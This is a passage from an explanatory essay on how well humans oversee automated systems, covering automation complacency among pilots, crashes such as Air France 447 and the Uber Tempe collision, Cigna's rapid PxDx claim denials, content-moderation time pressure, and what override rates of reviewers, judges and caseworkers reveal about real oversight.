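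Her claim about lost skill is easier to test. Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014), in *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, put sixteen airline pilots in a Boeing 747 simulator. Only two said they at least sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director, a display that shows pilots which control movements to make, turned off. Most still flew accurately by hand. The pilots had more frequent and more serious trouble with the mental work, such as keeping track of their position without a map display, deciding on the next navigational step and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots whose thoughts wandered more while the automation was flying also tended to do worse at this work.

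Bainbridge was therefore right about pilots' mental skills, but their manual skills held up better than she expected. Her point about mental skills is the important one for office work, because reviewing a file is entirely mental.

### A better machine and a worse monitor

These findings explain how improving a machine can make the person who checks it worse at catching its errors. Errors become rarer, so the reviewer expects fewer and finds a smaller share of them. The reviewer also gets less practice at recognising errors and has better grounds for attending to something else. Casner and Schooler (2014), in *Thoughts in Flight*, saw signs of this in 18 pilots who flew a simulated arrival into New York. The pilots reported thoughts unrelated to the flight 21% of the time when they were meeting their assigned altitudes and speeds, and 7% of the time when they were missing them. A higher level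 of automation gave them more time to think ahead, as its designers had hoped, but at both levels their minds wandered more when the flight was going well.

A system can let fewer errors through even if its reviewer misses a larger share of them, because the number that get through equals the number the machine makes multiplied by the share the reviewer misses. At the miss rates Wolfe and colleagues measured, volunteers checking 10,000 pictures would have missed 350 of 5,000 tools when tools were common and 30 of 100 when tools were rare. The total fell even though each tool was about four times as likely to be missed.

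The number of errors that get through can rise after a machine improves, if the improvement is too small to offset the drop in the monitor's catch rate. Suppose the benefits software used to make 200 wrong flags in every 10,000, and the clerk missed 40% of them, so 80 got through. An upgrade halves the wrong flags to 100, but the clerk, who now rarely sees one, misses 90%, so 90 get through. The clerk now catches 10 wrong flags, down from 120. An office that relied on a catch rate measured before the upgrade would greatly overestimate the protection it still had.

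### What monitoring pilots miss

Airlines have tried harder than most employers to make monitoring work. In 1972 the crew of Eastern Air Lines Flight 401 were preoccupied with a burned-out indicator bulb and didn't notice their aircraft descending into the Florida Everglades. Airlines responded by giving the two pilots separate roles. The "pilot flying" operates the controls, and the "pilot monitoring" mainly watches for problems and calls out when the aircraft approaches or leaves an assigned altitude.

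Casner and Schooler tested this second role with the same sixteen pilots who took part in the study of manual skills. The pilots averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. In the simulator, they missed 35 of 142 required altitude calls (25%), and only one pilot made every call.

Unlike Mackworth's subjects, the pilots did not get worse over time. The flight segments averaged about sixteen and a half minutes, long enough for laboratory volunteers to show most of their decline, but the pilots rarely watched for that long without interruption because they also talked to air traffic control or operated equipment. These duties interfered with monitoring. Pilots made 82% of their required calls when they were only monitoring, but 42% when they were busy with another duty.

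The pilots were also asked at intervals what they were thinking about, and 36% of the time they reported something unrelated to the flight. The effect depended on the phase of flight. Pilots get few natural breaks on an arrival, because one assigned altitude follows another, but on an approach they often wait for the controller's next instruction.

| Pilot's thoughts when next asked | Calls made on arrival | Calls made on approach |
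|---|---|---|
| About the flight | 53 of 58 (91%) | 16 of 23 (70%) |
| About something else | 15 of 22 (68%) | 12 of 13 (92%) |

On the approach, pilots seem to have kept most of their daydreaming to moments when nothing was due, so it did little harm. The arrival had fewer such moments, but they daydreamed anyway. The monitoring role itself also seemed to make pilots' minds wander more. While the automation flew, pilots in that role reported unrelated thoughts 41% of the time, compared with 21% for pilots in the flying role, although both were mostly watching the same machine.

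The study was small, and distraction and daydreaming did not explain a third of the missed calls. The other pilot in the simulator was working for the researchers and volunteered no help, whereas a real colleague might have made the call. Missing a call is also much less serious than having an accident. Still, the pilots were experienced and knew that researchers were observing them, and it is hard to see why an unobserved clerk would do better.

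### Three crashes

Real accidents combine the same weaknesses with others that simulator studies of attention would not reveal. Air France Flight 447 was crossing the Atlantic on the night of 1 June 2009 when ice crystals blocked the probes that measure airspeed. The speed readings became unreliable, the autopilot disconnected, and the two co-pilots had to fly by hand while the captain was on a break. According to the 2012 final report of the BEA, the French air accident investigators, the pilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The aircraft climbed, lost speed and stalled, meaning its wings no longer produced enough lift.

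A stall warning sounded continuously for 54 seconds, and neither pilot mentioned it. The pilot at the controls mostly kept the nose up, although recovery required lowering it. The warning was confusing. It stopped when the measured speed became so low that the system treated the reading as invalid, and it could start again when the nose came down. The captain returned but could not work out what was happening. The aircraft hit the sea less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot had disconnected, and all 228 people on board died.

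The crew of Flight 447 knew within seconds that something was wrong, so a lapse of vigilance does not explain the crash. They faced the problem Bainbridge had described, in which people who are out of practice at the controls must suddenly take over a hard case. The BEA found that the co-pilots had received no training in flying the aircraft by hand at high altitude. Automation only partly explains their inexperience, because even a pilot who flew by hand every day would hardly ever stall an airliner at cruising altitude.

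The crew of Asiana Flight 214, by contrast, were slow to see that anything was wrong. They were landing a Boeing 777 in San Francisco on 6 July 2013, and the captain at the controls was still training on that type. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) found that he had unintentionally put the autothrottle into a mode in which it no longer maintained the aircraft's speed. He believed it would still protect him.

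The speed fell to more than 30 knots below the target. The flight carried four pilots instead of the usual two, but nobody in the cockpit noticed in time, even though a simple instrument in plain view showed the speed, as Casner and Schooler emphasise. By the time the crew tried to abandon the landing, they were too low. The aircraft struck a seawall, and three of the 307 people on board died. In its 2014 report, the NTSB also cited fatigue, workload, the complexity of the autothrottle and Asiana's training, so complacency was one cause among several.

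In the third crash, on 18 March 2018, a test car driving itself with Uber's software killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A safety driver sat behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The NTSB's 2019 report found that the software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact but never classified her as a pedestrian. It sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the impact. The driver had been looking at a mobile phone for much of the trip and looked up about a second before the crash.

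The NTSB named the driver's failure to watch the road as the probable cause, but it also blamed Uber for doing too little about automation complacency. Uber had disabled the car's built-in emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving. It had also cut the number of people in each test car from two to one, and its managers rarely checked the recordings that would have shown drivers using their phones. This left the driver doing the boring but responsible work that Bainbridge had warned about, with hardly any support. Arizona prosecutors charged the driver but not Uber, and the driver pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023.

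### What aviation has and offices lack

Airline pilots monitor under much better conditions than the Tempe driver or the clerk in the benefits office. They must pass examinations to hold a licence, and under US rules they may not fly by instruments after six months of inactivity. Airlines regularly test them in simulators on failures that most will never meet in the air. A second pilot can challenge the first. Pilots can also report their own mistakes confidentially so that others can learn from near misses, and NASA has run the US reporting system since 1976. In most offices, nobody checks whether a reviewer who has approved every recommendation for two years could still recognise a bad one.

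Airline accidents are rare, but the evidence doesn't separate the effect of these measures from that of everything else that keeps aircraft safe. Engines are more reliable than they used to be, controllers watch from the ground, and cockpit alarms warn of terrain and other traffic. Much of the automation that makes monitoring difficult also prevents pilot errors. Pilots can omit a quarter of altitude calls in a simulator, yet airliners seldom crash, so the monitoring pilot is probably one layer of protection among many. Northwest Airlines Flight 188 flew past its destination in 2009 after its pilots had been out of contact for about an hour and a quarter, according to Plane & Pilot's *Monitoring What's Going On*, and nobody was hurt.

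Cross-checking also catches fewer errors when the people checking tend to make the same mistakes. If two pilots each missed a quarter of the signals independently, both would miss only one signal in sixteen. On the Asiana flight, several pilots shared the same fatigue and the same expectations about the autothrottle, so their mistakes were not independent. Training does not always give monitors what they need either. Plane & Pilot reports a NASA scientist's testimony that programmes may tell pilots to be vigilant without teaching them explicit techniques.

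The evidence is also biased in the other direction, because investigators study flights on which monitoring failed, but not those on which a pilot noticed a wrong altitude and corrected it. Crews may therefore contribute more than a list of crashes implies. *The ironies of human factors* (2025) argues that safety engineers wrongly treat human variability as a liability, even though training, procedures and automation would rarely work without people's ability to adapt.

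Aviation's record is thus good evidence that the whole arrangement works, but weak evidence for any one part. An office that copies only the use of a second person to check the work is relying on a part that often fails when tested alone. Such an office also lacks the quick feedback that cockpits naturally provide. A pilot who misses an altitude may learn of it within a minute, whereas a clerk may never hear that a payment was wrongly stopped.

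Office software can make the problem worse. In *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, Spatola (2026) summarises his experiments on AI assistance. Over time, people relied more on formats built for immediate efficiency, especially those that gave direct answers instead of helping them think. When the system later gave wrong guidance, people who had come to rely on it were less able to detect even obvious errors. The article, written for policymakers, gives no sample sizes or effect sizes, so it does not show how large the loss was, but the direction agrees with the research on complacency.

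An office manager would struggle to see this happening. The assistant would cut the time per case from the first week, while the reviewers would gradually get worse at spotting its errors, and their decline would become apparent only when it made a serious one. Spatola recommends testing whether officials can still detect the system's failures after repeated use, as airlines test their pilots in simulators.

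## What happens to review when there are seconds for each decision?

Even an alert reviewer needs time, and an outsider can estimate how much time a reviewer has. Multiply the number of reviewers by the seconds each one works, then divide by the number of cases. If a proper check takes longer than that, the team can properly check only a share of the cases. With R reviewers who each work H seconds, N cases, and a proper check that takes c seconds:

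- time per case = (R × H) ÷ N
- share of cases the team can properly check = (R × H) ÷ (N × c), up to a maximum of 1

Suppose ten reviewers each spend six hours a day on cases. With 720 cases a day, they have 300 seconds for each. If a proper check takes 240 seconds, they can check every case and have a fifth of their time to spare. If the caseload then grows tenfold to 7,200 with the same staff, they have 30 seconds for each case. They can properly check only 900 cases a day, or one in eight. Checking them all would take 80 reviewers.

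The team can properly check 900 cases only by leaving the other 6,300 unread. A rule requiring a signature on every case pushes reviewers to spend 30 seconds on each instead. If they would only reach the decisive document in the third minute, they may then properly check none of the cases.

Throughput pressure, meaning targets or queues that leave less time than a proper check needs, also pushes reviewers towards whichever answer is quicker. If only a disagreement requires a form, as in the invented benefits office, a ten-minute form takes as long as reviewing twenty cases. The model leaves out this effect and the lapses of attention common among people who monitor reliable machines, so its result is an upper limit on what the team can check.

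### Cigna's 1.2 seconds

The American health insurer Cigna uses a process called PxDx, short for "procedure to diagnosis", to review claims after a patient has had a test or treatment. Software compares the procedure code with the diagnosis code that the patient's doctor submitted. If the pair is on Cigna's list, Cigna pays automatically. If it isn't, the claim goes to a medical director, a doctor employed by Cigna, who can sign a denial saying the procedure was not medically necessary.

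In March 2023 ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, published *How Cigna Saves Millions by Having Its Doctors Reject Claims Without Reading Them*. According to the internal records it obtained, Cigna's doctors denied over 300,000 claims in two months of 2022 and spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each, or about 100 hours in total. If a proper check took five minutes, reviewing the same claims would have taken 25,000 hours, or about 78 doctors working full time for both months.

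According to the records, one medical director denied roughly 60,000 claims in a single month. If the director had spent a 160-hour month on nothing else, that would have allowed 9.6 seconds for each claim. At the reported average time per claim, the whole month's denials would have taken 20 hours. A former Cigna doctor described an even faster pace of ten seconds to sign a batch of 50. Former employees told ProPublica that the directors did not see patient records. The company sent directors a monthly scorecard showing how many PxDx cases they had cleared.

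Before PxDx, Cigna had found it cheaper to pay small bills without looking at them, because an ordinary denial, which passed through a nurse and a medical director, could cost a few hundred dollars to process. In 2014 it considered adding a nerve test to the PxDx list. Its officials estimated that this would produce more than 17,800 denials a year and save about $2.4 million, or roughly $135 per denial. That would not have paid for an ordinary review, so PxDx made it profitable to deny such claims only because the doctor's part took almost no time.

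Cigna disputes much of this. In the *Joint Scheduling Report Pursuant to Rule 26(f)* (2025), which both sides filed in a lawsuit over PxDx, it called the 1.2-second figure inaccurate but gave no other. It said that directors reviewed the procedure, diagnosis code, coverage policy and other basic information before they approved a denial. In July 2023, it had complained of an "inaccurate portrayal" in the press (Cigna, 2023). In a longer public defence, Cigna said that the process covered about 50 low-cost tests and procedures, that it paid 94% of the claims automatically, and that the denials made up less than 1% of all its claims.

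In its formal answer to the lawsuit, Cigna (2025) also denied that PxDx was an algorithm, but admitted using it to determine whether services were medically necessary. The label matters little here, because a doctor who signs whatever a simple list produces contributes no more than one who signs the output of a sophisticated model.

### What a physician-decision law requires

Many American states require that a doctor make any decision to refuse an insurance claim on medical grounds. Under California's Health and Safety Code, only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to evaluate the clinical issues, may deny or modify a request for care for reasons of medical necessity. Patients insured by Cigna sued in 2023, arguing that the company's use of PxDx broke this law and the promise in their plans that a medical director would make such decisions. Cigna replied that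 its medical directors did make them, because they approved the denials.

In the US District Court for the Eastern District of California's *Order Granting in Part and Denying in Part Defendants' Motion to Dismiss* (2025), the judge rejected Cigna's reading of the plans, which would have let an algorithm decide "so long as a medical director pushes the button". He found that this reading conflicted with the plans' plain language, even under the standard that defers most to an insurer's interpretation. On the state law, he reasoned that, as alleged, doctors who spent an average of 1.2 seconds on each request could not even oversee the algorithm.

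At that stage a judge has to accept the plaintiffs' allegations as true, so the ruling did not establish that the doctors had spent 1.2 seconds. It also removed much of the case. Cigna produced evidence that three of the six patients' claims had never gone through PxDx, and the patients had none to the contrary. The judge also dismissed the claim for unpaid benefits, with permission to amend it, because the patients had not identified the plan terms that entitled them to payment. Some of the patients could still sue Cigna for breaching its duties to them in running their plans and for unfair competition under California law. Patients can therefore complain that nobody qualified made the decision, even if they have not first proved that the decision was wrong.

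The case is still open. Hoff (2026) reported in *Cigna Patients Seek Hefty Class In Cigna Auto Denials Suit* that the plaintiffs asked on 30 October to represent a class of 3 million people. In the *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026), the parties proposed that Cigna respond by 11 January 2027. The court's earlier schedule set the trial for 30 November 2027.

Some legislatures have since tried to prevent the click of a button from counting as a decision. California's Physicians Make Decisions Act, in force since January 2025, forbids AI tools from denying, delaying or modifying care on grounds of medical necessity, and requires the human decision-maker to consider the patient's medical history and circumstances. Arizona's law, in force since July 2026, requires a medical director to review each denial individually and exercise independent medical judgement.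 Neither law sets a minimum review time, so an insurer could still comply on paper with too few doctors. But where the law requires reviewers to consider a patient's history, investigators can check whether anyone opened the file.

### Robo-signing before AI

American banks had a similar scandal in 2010 without any AI. In many states, a lender must go to court to foreclose on a home and file an affidavit, a sworn statement by someone with personal knowledge of the debt. Foreclosures soared after the housing crash, and mortgage companies assigned a few employees to sign the affidavits in bulk. Jeffrey Stephan of GMAC Mortgage testified that he signed about 10,000 foreclosure documents a month, which allows less than a minute for each in a 160-hour month, and that he did not check most of what he was swearing to. The press called the practice "robo-signing".

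GMAC halted evictions in 23 states in September 2010, and other large lenders suspended foreclosures soon after. In 2012 the five largest mortgage servicers agreed to a settlement of about $25 billion with the federal government and 49 states, covering this and other abuses.

Robo-signing also shows why signing without checking can look harmless. Federal bank regulators examined about 2,800 foreclosure files for the *Interagency Review of Foreclosure Policies and Practices* (2011). The borrowers were seriously behind on their payments, so most of the unread affidavits reached the right result. But the examiners also found foreclosures that should not have gone ahead, for example because the borrower had military protection, had just filed for bankruptcy or was keeping up with a trial plan for reduced payments. A signer who looked for these exceptions would have had a reason to stop. The regulators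 concluded that the servicers' processes had critical weaknesses.

### Content moderation

Cigna's doctors and the robo-signers handled claims and debts that mostly followed a standard form. Content moderators, who decide whether posts break a platform's rules, have to judge almost anything people publish. In *Who Moderates the Social Media Giants?* (2020), Paul Barrett of New York University reported that about 15,000 moderators, most of them employed by contractors, reviewed some three million Facebook posts a day. If each worked five days in seven, a moderator on shift would have had about 280 posts to review, or 90 seconds for each in seven hours of uninterrupted work.

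Content moderators have often described having only seconds for each decision. The Guardian reported in 2017 that Facebook's moderators often had just ten seconds. Time magazine reported in 2022 that a contractor in Nairobi expected its staff to average 50 seconds per decision. Candie Frazier, who sued TikTok in December 2021, alleged that she worked twelve-hour shifts, with no more than 25 seconds for each video and several videos on her screen at once. The press accounts rely partly on workers with grievances.

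Others had more time. Isabella Plunkett, who moderated Facebook posts in Dublin and gave evidence to an Irish parliamentary committee in 2021, said she reviewed about 100 items a day, or roughly four minutes each. The differences are plausible because the work varies. A moderator can recognise a pornographic photograph in a second, but cannot judge a ten-minute video in 25 seconds unless the violation comes early or the software has marked where it occurs.

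Moderators also have accuracy targets. The Verge reported in 2019 that Facebook's contractor in Phoenix was supposed to reach 95%. Auditors rechecked a sample of each moderator's decisions and counted how often they agreed. The score is useful but can hide failures. In a queue where one post in twenty breaks the rules, a moderator who approved every post without looking would score 95%. The score also measures agreement with the auditor, so a moderator has reason to guess what the auditor would decide. Mark Zuckerberg, Facebook's chief executive, acknowledged in 2018 that its reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten. Barrett calculated that at three million posts a day, this meant about 300,000 mistakes daily.

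The European Union's Digital Services Act requires the largest platforms to publish how many moderators they employ for each official EU language and to report on the accuracy of their automated tools. In its first report, in 2023, X (formerly Twitter) listed 2,294 moderators working in English and 81 in German. If German posts arrive faster than 81 people can read them, spare capacity in English does not help, and an average for the whole company would hide the shortage.

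The Act does not require platforms to report how long a person spends on each decision. They must publish the median time they take to act on a complaint about illegal content, but this includes the hours or days a complaint waits in a queue, so a platform can report a long median even if its moderators are rushed. The EU also runs a public database in which platforms record each restriction they impose and whether they used automation. Trujillo, Fagni and Cresci studied 353 million records that eight platforms submitted in its first 100 days and found many inconsistencies, most of all in X's data. Outsiders still can't calculate how long a platform's reviewers spend on each decision, as ProPublica's records allowed for Cigna.

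People are making a smaller share of moderation decisions. TikTok said in August 2025, while planning to cut hundreds of moderation jobs in Britain, that automation identified and took down over 85% of the content it removed for breaking its rules. This figure doesn't measure how much harmful material the software left up or how many of the removals were mistakes. Automation could give the remaining moderators more time per item, but only if the company cuts staff more slowly than the queue shrinks. The software also tends to take the easy cases, so moderators need more time for each remaining one.

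When software removes a user's post, a person may not become involved until the user complains. The Digital Services Act requires platforms to handle such complaints under the supervision of qualified staff and forbids deciding them solely by automated means. This moves the human check from every decision to the contested ones, so its value depends on how many people with a good case complain.

### When speed is harmless

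Fast bulk decisions can be sound when the cases are simple, the errors are easy to reverse, and someone regularly checks a sample. A doctor doesn't need to spend four minutes confirming that a test and a diagnosis are both on a list. Patients have no reason to object when Cigna pays 94% of the claims in this process without a doctor's review, and a wrong payment costs the plan a few hundred dollars at most.

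Cigna's denials are harder to defend on those terms. The company compares PxDx with the code checks used by Medicare, the federal health programme for older people. But ProPublica reported that Medicare's automatic system rejects wrongly coded claims and does not refuse payment on medical grounds. Cigna used PxDx on a claim from Nick van Terheyden, himself a doctor, and refused to pay for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency. Deciding whether he needed the test was not as simple as comparing codes. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the refusal because van Terheyden's records showed no earlier deficiency, which he could hardly have documented without a test.

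The denials can be reversed, at least formally. Cigna says that a physician can resubmit a claim with an updated diagnosis code, and that patients who use doctors in its network should not be billed for the refused amount. Van Terheyden won seven months after his test, when an outside reviewer had examined his records. Cigna estimated in one internal document that only 5% of people would appeal a PxDx denial. In a letter to the company, reported by ProPublica, Representative Cathy McMorris Rodgers cited a reversal rate of about 80% for appealed refusals of prior authorisation. Those refusals come from a different process, and people with strong cases may be more likely to appeal, so the figure can't be applied directly to PxDx, but it is a reason to test the denials that nobody appealed.

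Reviewers could estimate how often the software is wrong by checking a random sample. The ten reviewers who have 7,200 cases a day and time to check 900 could draw 300 at random and check them properly, which would take 20 of their 60 hours. If they found no errors, they could be about 95% confident that fewer than 1% of all the cases were wrong. They could spend the other 40 hours on the 600 cases where a mistake would do most harm and let the software decide the rest. This assumes that the reviewers recognise errors when they see them. An error rate of 1% would also mean up to 72 wrong decisions a day, which an office might accept for duplicate invoices but not for suspended benefits.

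The average time per case in that arrangement would still be 30 seconds, the same as for a team that glanced at every case. An average of a few seconds is therefore a reason to investigate, but carefully rechecking the cases that nobody opened would reveal more. Cigna's public defence of PxDx does not mention any random check of its denials.

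## How often do people overrule the machine, and what does that show?

Offices seldom record how carefully a reviewer looked at a case, but many record whether the reviewer agreed with the software. The override rate is the share of recommendations that reviewers reject or change. A low rate may mean that the software is good or that nobody is checking it.

Some overrides correct a wrong recommendation, and others spoil a correct one. The mix depends on the error rate (the share of recommendations that are wrong), the catch rate (the share of wrong recommendations that the reviewer overrides) and the false-override rate (the share of correct recommendations that the reviewer overrides):

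- override rate = error rate × catch rate + (1 − error rate) × false-override rate

Suppose the software makes 10,000 yes-or-no recommendations, of which 5% are wrong, and the reviewer overrides 3%. Very different reviewers could produce that record.

| Reviewer | Wrong recommendations overridden | Correct recommendations overridden | Override rate | Catch rate | Wrong decisions left |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
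| Careful | 300 of 500 | 0 of 9,500 | 3% | 60% | 200 |
| Picks cases at random | 15 of 500 | 285 of 9,500 | 3% | 3% | 770 |
| Always objects to the wrong cases | 0 of 500 | 300 of 9,500 | 3% | 0% | 800 |

Without a reviewer, 500 decisions would have been wrong. The careful reviewer removes more than half of these errors, while the other reviewers increase the total.

### A ceiling on the catch rate

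The override rate does set one firm limit. A reviewer cannot catch more errors than they make overrides, so the error rate times the catch rate can't exceed the override rate. Dividing by the error rate gives the ceiling:

- catch rate ≤ override rate ÷ error rate

If 5% of recommendations are wrong and the reviewer overrides 0.58% of all recommendations, the reviewer catches at most 11.6% of the errors, even if every override is right. Calculating this limit requires an independent estimate of the error rate, but no information about the reviewer beyond the override rate. If only 0.5% of recommendations were wrong, a reviewer who overrode 0.58% could have caught every error.

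An override rate sets only an upper limit on how many errors people catch. People who override often may be catching every error or none, so the large share of drug alerts that clinicians dismiss doesn't show that they check carefully, and a 39% rejection rate in a coding tool doesn't necessarily reflect better checking than a 3% rate.

The 0.58% figure comes from Poland, where in 2014 the government introduced software that sorted unemployed people into three profiles, which determined the help they could apply for. The legal scholar Jędrzej Niklas describes a questionnaire with set answers, including 22 for a question about the main obstacle to finding work. The software put 2% of people in the first profile, 65% in the second and 33% in the third. According to *Changing social citizenship through information technology*, the ministry advised counsellors to hide the questionnaire and its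 set answers from the people they interviewed, to prevent abuse.

Job-centre counsellors could change the questionnaire's result, but they did so in only about 0.58% of cases, according to the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The figure doesn't show how often the questionnaire was wrong. But if it misplaced more than about 12 people in 1,000, which seems very likely, the counsellors left most of its mistakes uncorrected.

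But counsellors may have disagreed with the software more often than the figure suggests. After an interview, they entered many of the answers themselves, choosing from the closed list. A counsellor who thought someone needed training could have picked answers likely to produce a suitable profile, and the record would then show agreement. An override rate leaves out any disagreement that happens before the software gives its result.

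In *When a Human Says "No" to a Computer*, Sztandar-Sztanderska and Zieleńska (2022) looked beyond the counsellors' psychology and identified factors in policy, job centre organisation, professionalism and technology that shaped their oversight. The government decided to end the profiling by December 2019, after criticism from campaigners, judges and a human rights watchdog, according to AlgorithmWatch's *Poland*.

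### When agreeing is less work

An office can lower its override rate without improving its software, as the invented benefits office does with its refusal form. The British Home Office uses a tool called Identify and Prioritise Immigration Cases (IPIC), which recommends people for immigration decisions and enforcement, including removal from the country. The campaign group Privacy International spent a year seeking documents about the tool under freedom of information law. Its *Automating the hostile environment* reports that officials must explain a decision to reject a recommendation but not a decision to accept one. They also have longer to change a rejection than an acceptance.

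These rules lower both the catch rate and the false-override rate, and leave an official less time to reconsider a doubtful approval. The disclosed documents do not show how often this happens, and Privacy International has not published an override rate for IPIC. The government has said that a person remains responsible for each decision.

In August 2025 the group complained to the Information Commissioner's Office about IPIC and a second tool, which supports reviews of whether migrants on bail should keep wearing GPS ankle tags. The trade publication PPC Land reported that this tool processed 1,768 reviews between May and August 2023. According to Privacy International's *PI alerts regulator about the use of algorithms by the UK* (2025), reviewers could only accept or reject its recommendation, which was typically to keep the tag or replace it with a device the person carries. A reviewer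 who thought neither option was appropriate could not record that, so even a reluctant acceptance would count as agreement.

### A fault that tested the reviewers

Allegheny County in Pennsylvania, which includes Pittsburgh, offered a rare chance to observe reviewers facing known errors. Since 2016, staff on its child-welfare hotline have used the Allegheny Family Screening Tool, which scores each report of suspected abuse or neglect from 1 to 20. The staff decide whether to open an investigation. For the highest scores, the county expected them to open one unless a supervisor approved an exception.

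A technical fault made the tool miscalculate some inputs, so staff saw scores that differed from those the model should have given. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova (2020) later recalculated the scores and compared them with the staff's decisions. The staff had changed their decisions when the tool arrived, so they weren't ignoring it. But they were less likely to follow a score when it was wrong, even when departing from it required a supervisor's approval.

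This is better evidence of substantive oversight than any override rate, because it shows that staff were more likely to override scores that were wrong. But "wrong" here means different from the intended score, which could itself misjudge a child's risk. The staff also had information that the model lacked, because they had spoken to the person who made the report. A clerk who sees only a claim number and a score would have had nothing to compare the faulty score with.

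Their overrides also reduced the racial disparity in investigations. Hao-Fei Cheng and colleagues (2022) estimated that following the tool alone would have produced a 20% disparity between Black and white children in the rate of investigation, compared with 9% under the workers' actual decisions. In interviews, workers said they looked at the whole situation and tried to compensate for what they saw as the tool's limitations.

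### Judges who overrule the score

American judges also often disagree with software, but the results are much less reassuring. Before a trial, a judge decides whether to release the defendant and on what terms. Many courts give the judge a risk score, which estimates how likely the defendant is to miss court or be arrested again. In 2011 Kentucky required judges to consider such a score and made release without money bail the default for defendants at low or moderate risk.

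In Kentucky, Megan Stevenson found that releases rose only slightly, and that the change faded as judges returned to their old habits. Alex Albright found that judges there were more likely to depart from the default for Black defendants at moderate risk than for similar white defendants. Overrides reduced a racial disparity in Allegheny County but added one in Kentucky, so we can tell little about whether overrides are fair from the fact that they happen.

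It is difficult to check whether judges' overrides are accurate, because a court can see whether defendants return only if they are released. When a judge detains someone the software would have released, nobody finds out what that person would have done. Victoria Angelova, Will Dobbie and Crystal Yang (2023) addressed this by studying a court that assigned defendants to judges almost at random, which let them compare judges with similar caseloads.

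One study found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random. The other 10% beat the algorithm on both accuracy and fairness. They seemed to make more use of relevant information the algorithm lacked, and to react less to striking events. An average for the whole court would have hidden the judges whose overrides improved on the algorithm.

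In Dane County, Wisconsin, researchers randomly chose the cases in which a judge would see an algorithm's risk score. Eli Ben-Michael, Kosuke Imai and colleagues (2024) found that seeing the score did not significantly improve the judge's decisions on cash bail, but that decisions based on the score alone would have been worse than the judge's.

### Explanations that win agreement

In *The Narrative AI Advantage*, Lane, Boussioux and colleagues (2025) worked with MIT Solve, a programme that funds social ventures, to test whether giving reviewers the reasons behind a recommendation helps them find its mistakes. The 228 evaluators, 72 experts and 156 community screeners, decided which of 48 entries to a global health competition should pass its first round. Some worked without AI. Others saw a pass-or-fail recommendation from the language model GPT-4, either alone or with a written rationale.

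Evaluators with AI help were 9 percentage points more likely to fail an entry. On criteria that called for personal judgement, they followed recommendations 12 points more often when these came with a rationale. On factual criteria the rationale made no significant difference, and experts reacted much as the other evaluators did. Mouse-tracking data showed that evaluators who clicked more on a recommendation to fail an entry on factual grounds were more likely to override it, although they may have looked harder because they already doubted the advice.

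Reviewers will often agree with a good system even if they never see its advice, so the raw agreement rate overstates its influence, and it is important to compare them with people who worked without AI. *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), which covers 3,002 decisions from an experiment, reports that evaluators with AI were 19% more likely to side with its recommendations than those without it.

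That version reported that both kinds of AI help improved the quality of screening, and that rationales increased agreement but did not improve quality further. A later version appears less favourable to rationales. Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that recommendations improved decisions when given alone but not when given with a rationale. Evaluators who read a rationale were more likely to reject entries that an independent expert panel would have passed. The researchers concluded that the rationales replaced checking and suppressed "productive overrides", in which a person correctly rejects bad advice.

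The panel's verdict is an opinion about untested ideas, so "wrong" is less certain than in a task with a known answer. But *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) reports a similar result from a separate experiment, in which written explanations made people rely somewhat more on AI predictions but did not substantially change the accuracy of their decisions.

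### Does a person improve the result?

How often people agree with the machine matters less than whether their decisions get better, and many experiments have measured that. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments from 2020 to 2023 that reported how well people did alone, how well AI did alone and how well the two did together. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's advice.

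Hedges' g expresses the gap between two groups' average performance in standard deviations. People working with AI did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever was better alone, the person or the AI (g = −0.23). When people were better than the AI, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). When the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54).

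Vaccaro and colleagues illustrate the difference with an experiment in which the AI was equally accurate on several tasks. In spotting fake hotel reviews, the AI was right 73% of the time, people 55% and the two together 69%, so for every 100 reviews people must have introduced four more errors than they corrected. In classifying pictures of birds, the AI was again right 73% of the time, people 81% and the two together 90%, so people must have corrected at least 17 of the AI's 27 errors per 100 pictures, or 63%.

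Most people in an ordinary office will not know in advance which of these situations they are in. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also worse at telling when to trust it. That would be a problem for a law that puts an untrained clerk in charge of an accurate model. But the experiments mostly scored performance on a set task, and did not measure whether a person could take in new evidence or explain a decision to the claimant, which are other reasons to keep a person involved.

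Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026) updated their earlier analysis for generative AI in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find and code 1,955 comparisons from 420 papers. People with AI again beat people alone (g = 0.53). In the 171 comparisons that also measured AI alone, people with AI again did worse than the better of people alone and AI alone (g = −0.35). The researchers checked only small samples of the agents' work themselves. They also left out simple predictive models and rule-based tools, so the older analysis applies more closely to risk scores in courts and welfare offices.

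The 2024 analysis found that explanations made no significant difference, while the 2026 update associated them with larger gains over people working alone. That association is exploratory, because studies that provide explanations may also differ from other studies in other ways. It is consistent with the MIT Solve experiment, since a rationale that makes people agree with the AI more often can help them when the AI is usually right, but harms their decisions in the cases where it is wrong.

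### Rejecting good advice

People also reject advice they would do better to follow. Berkeley Dietvorst, Joseph Simmons and Cade Massey (2015) asked volunteers to choose between a statistical model's forecasts and a person's, with a bonus for accuracy. One task was to use business students' applications to predict how well they would do. Volunteers who had watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, were less likely to choose it than those who had not, even when they had seen it outperform the human forecaster. The researchers called this "algorithm aversion".

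A reviewer with this attitude might override more often after one conspicuous failure without getting any better at finding errors, and the number of wrong decisions would then rise. An office that sets a minimum override rate to show that its reviewers are paying attention could produce the same effect, because the quickest way to meet a quota is to override decisions at random.

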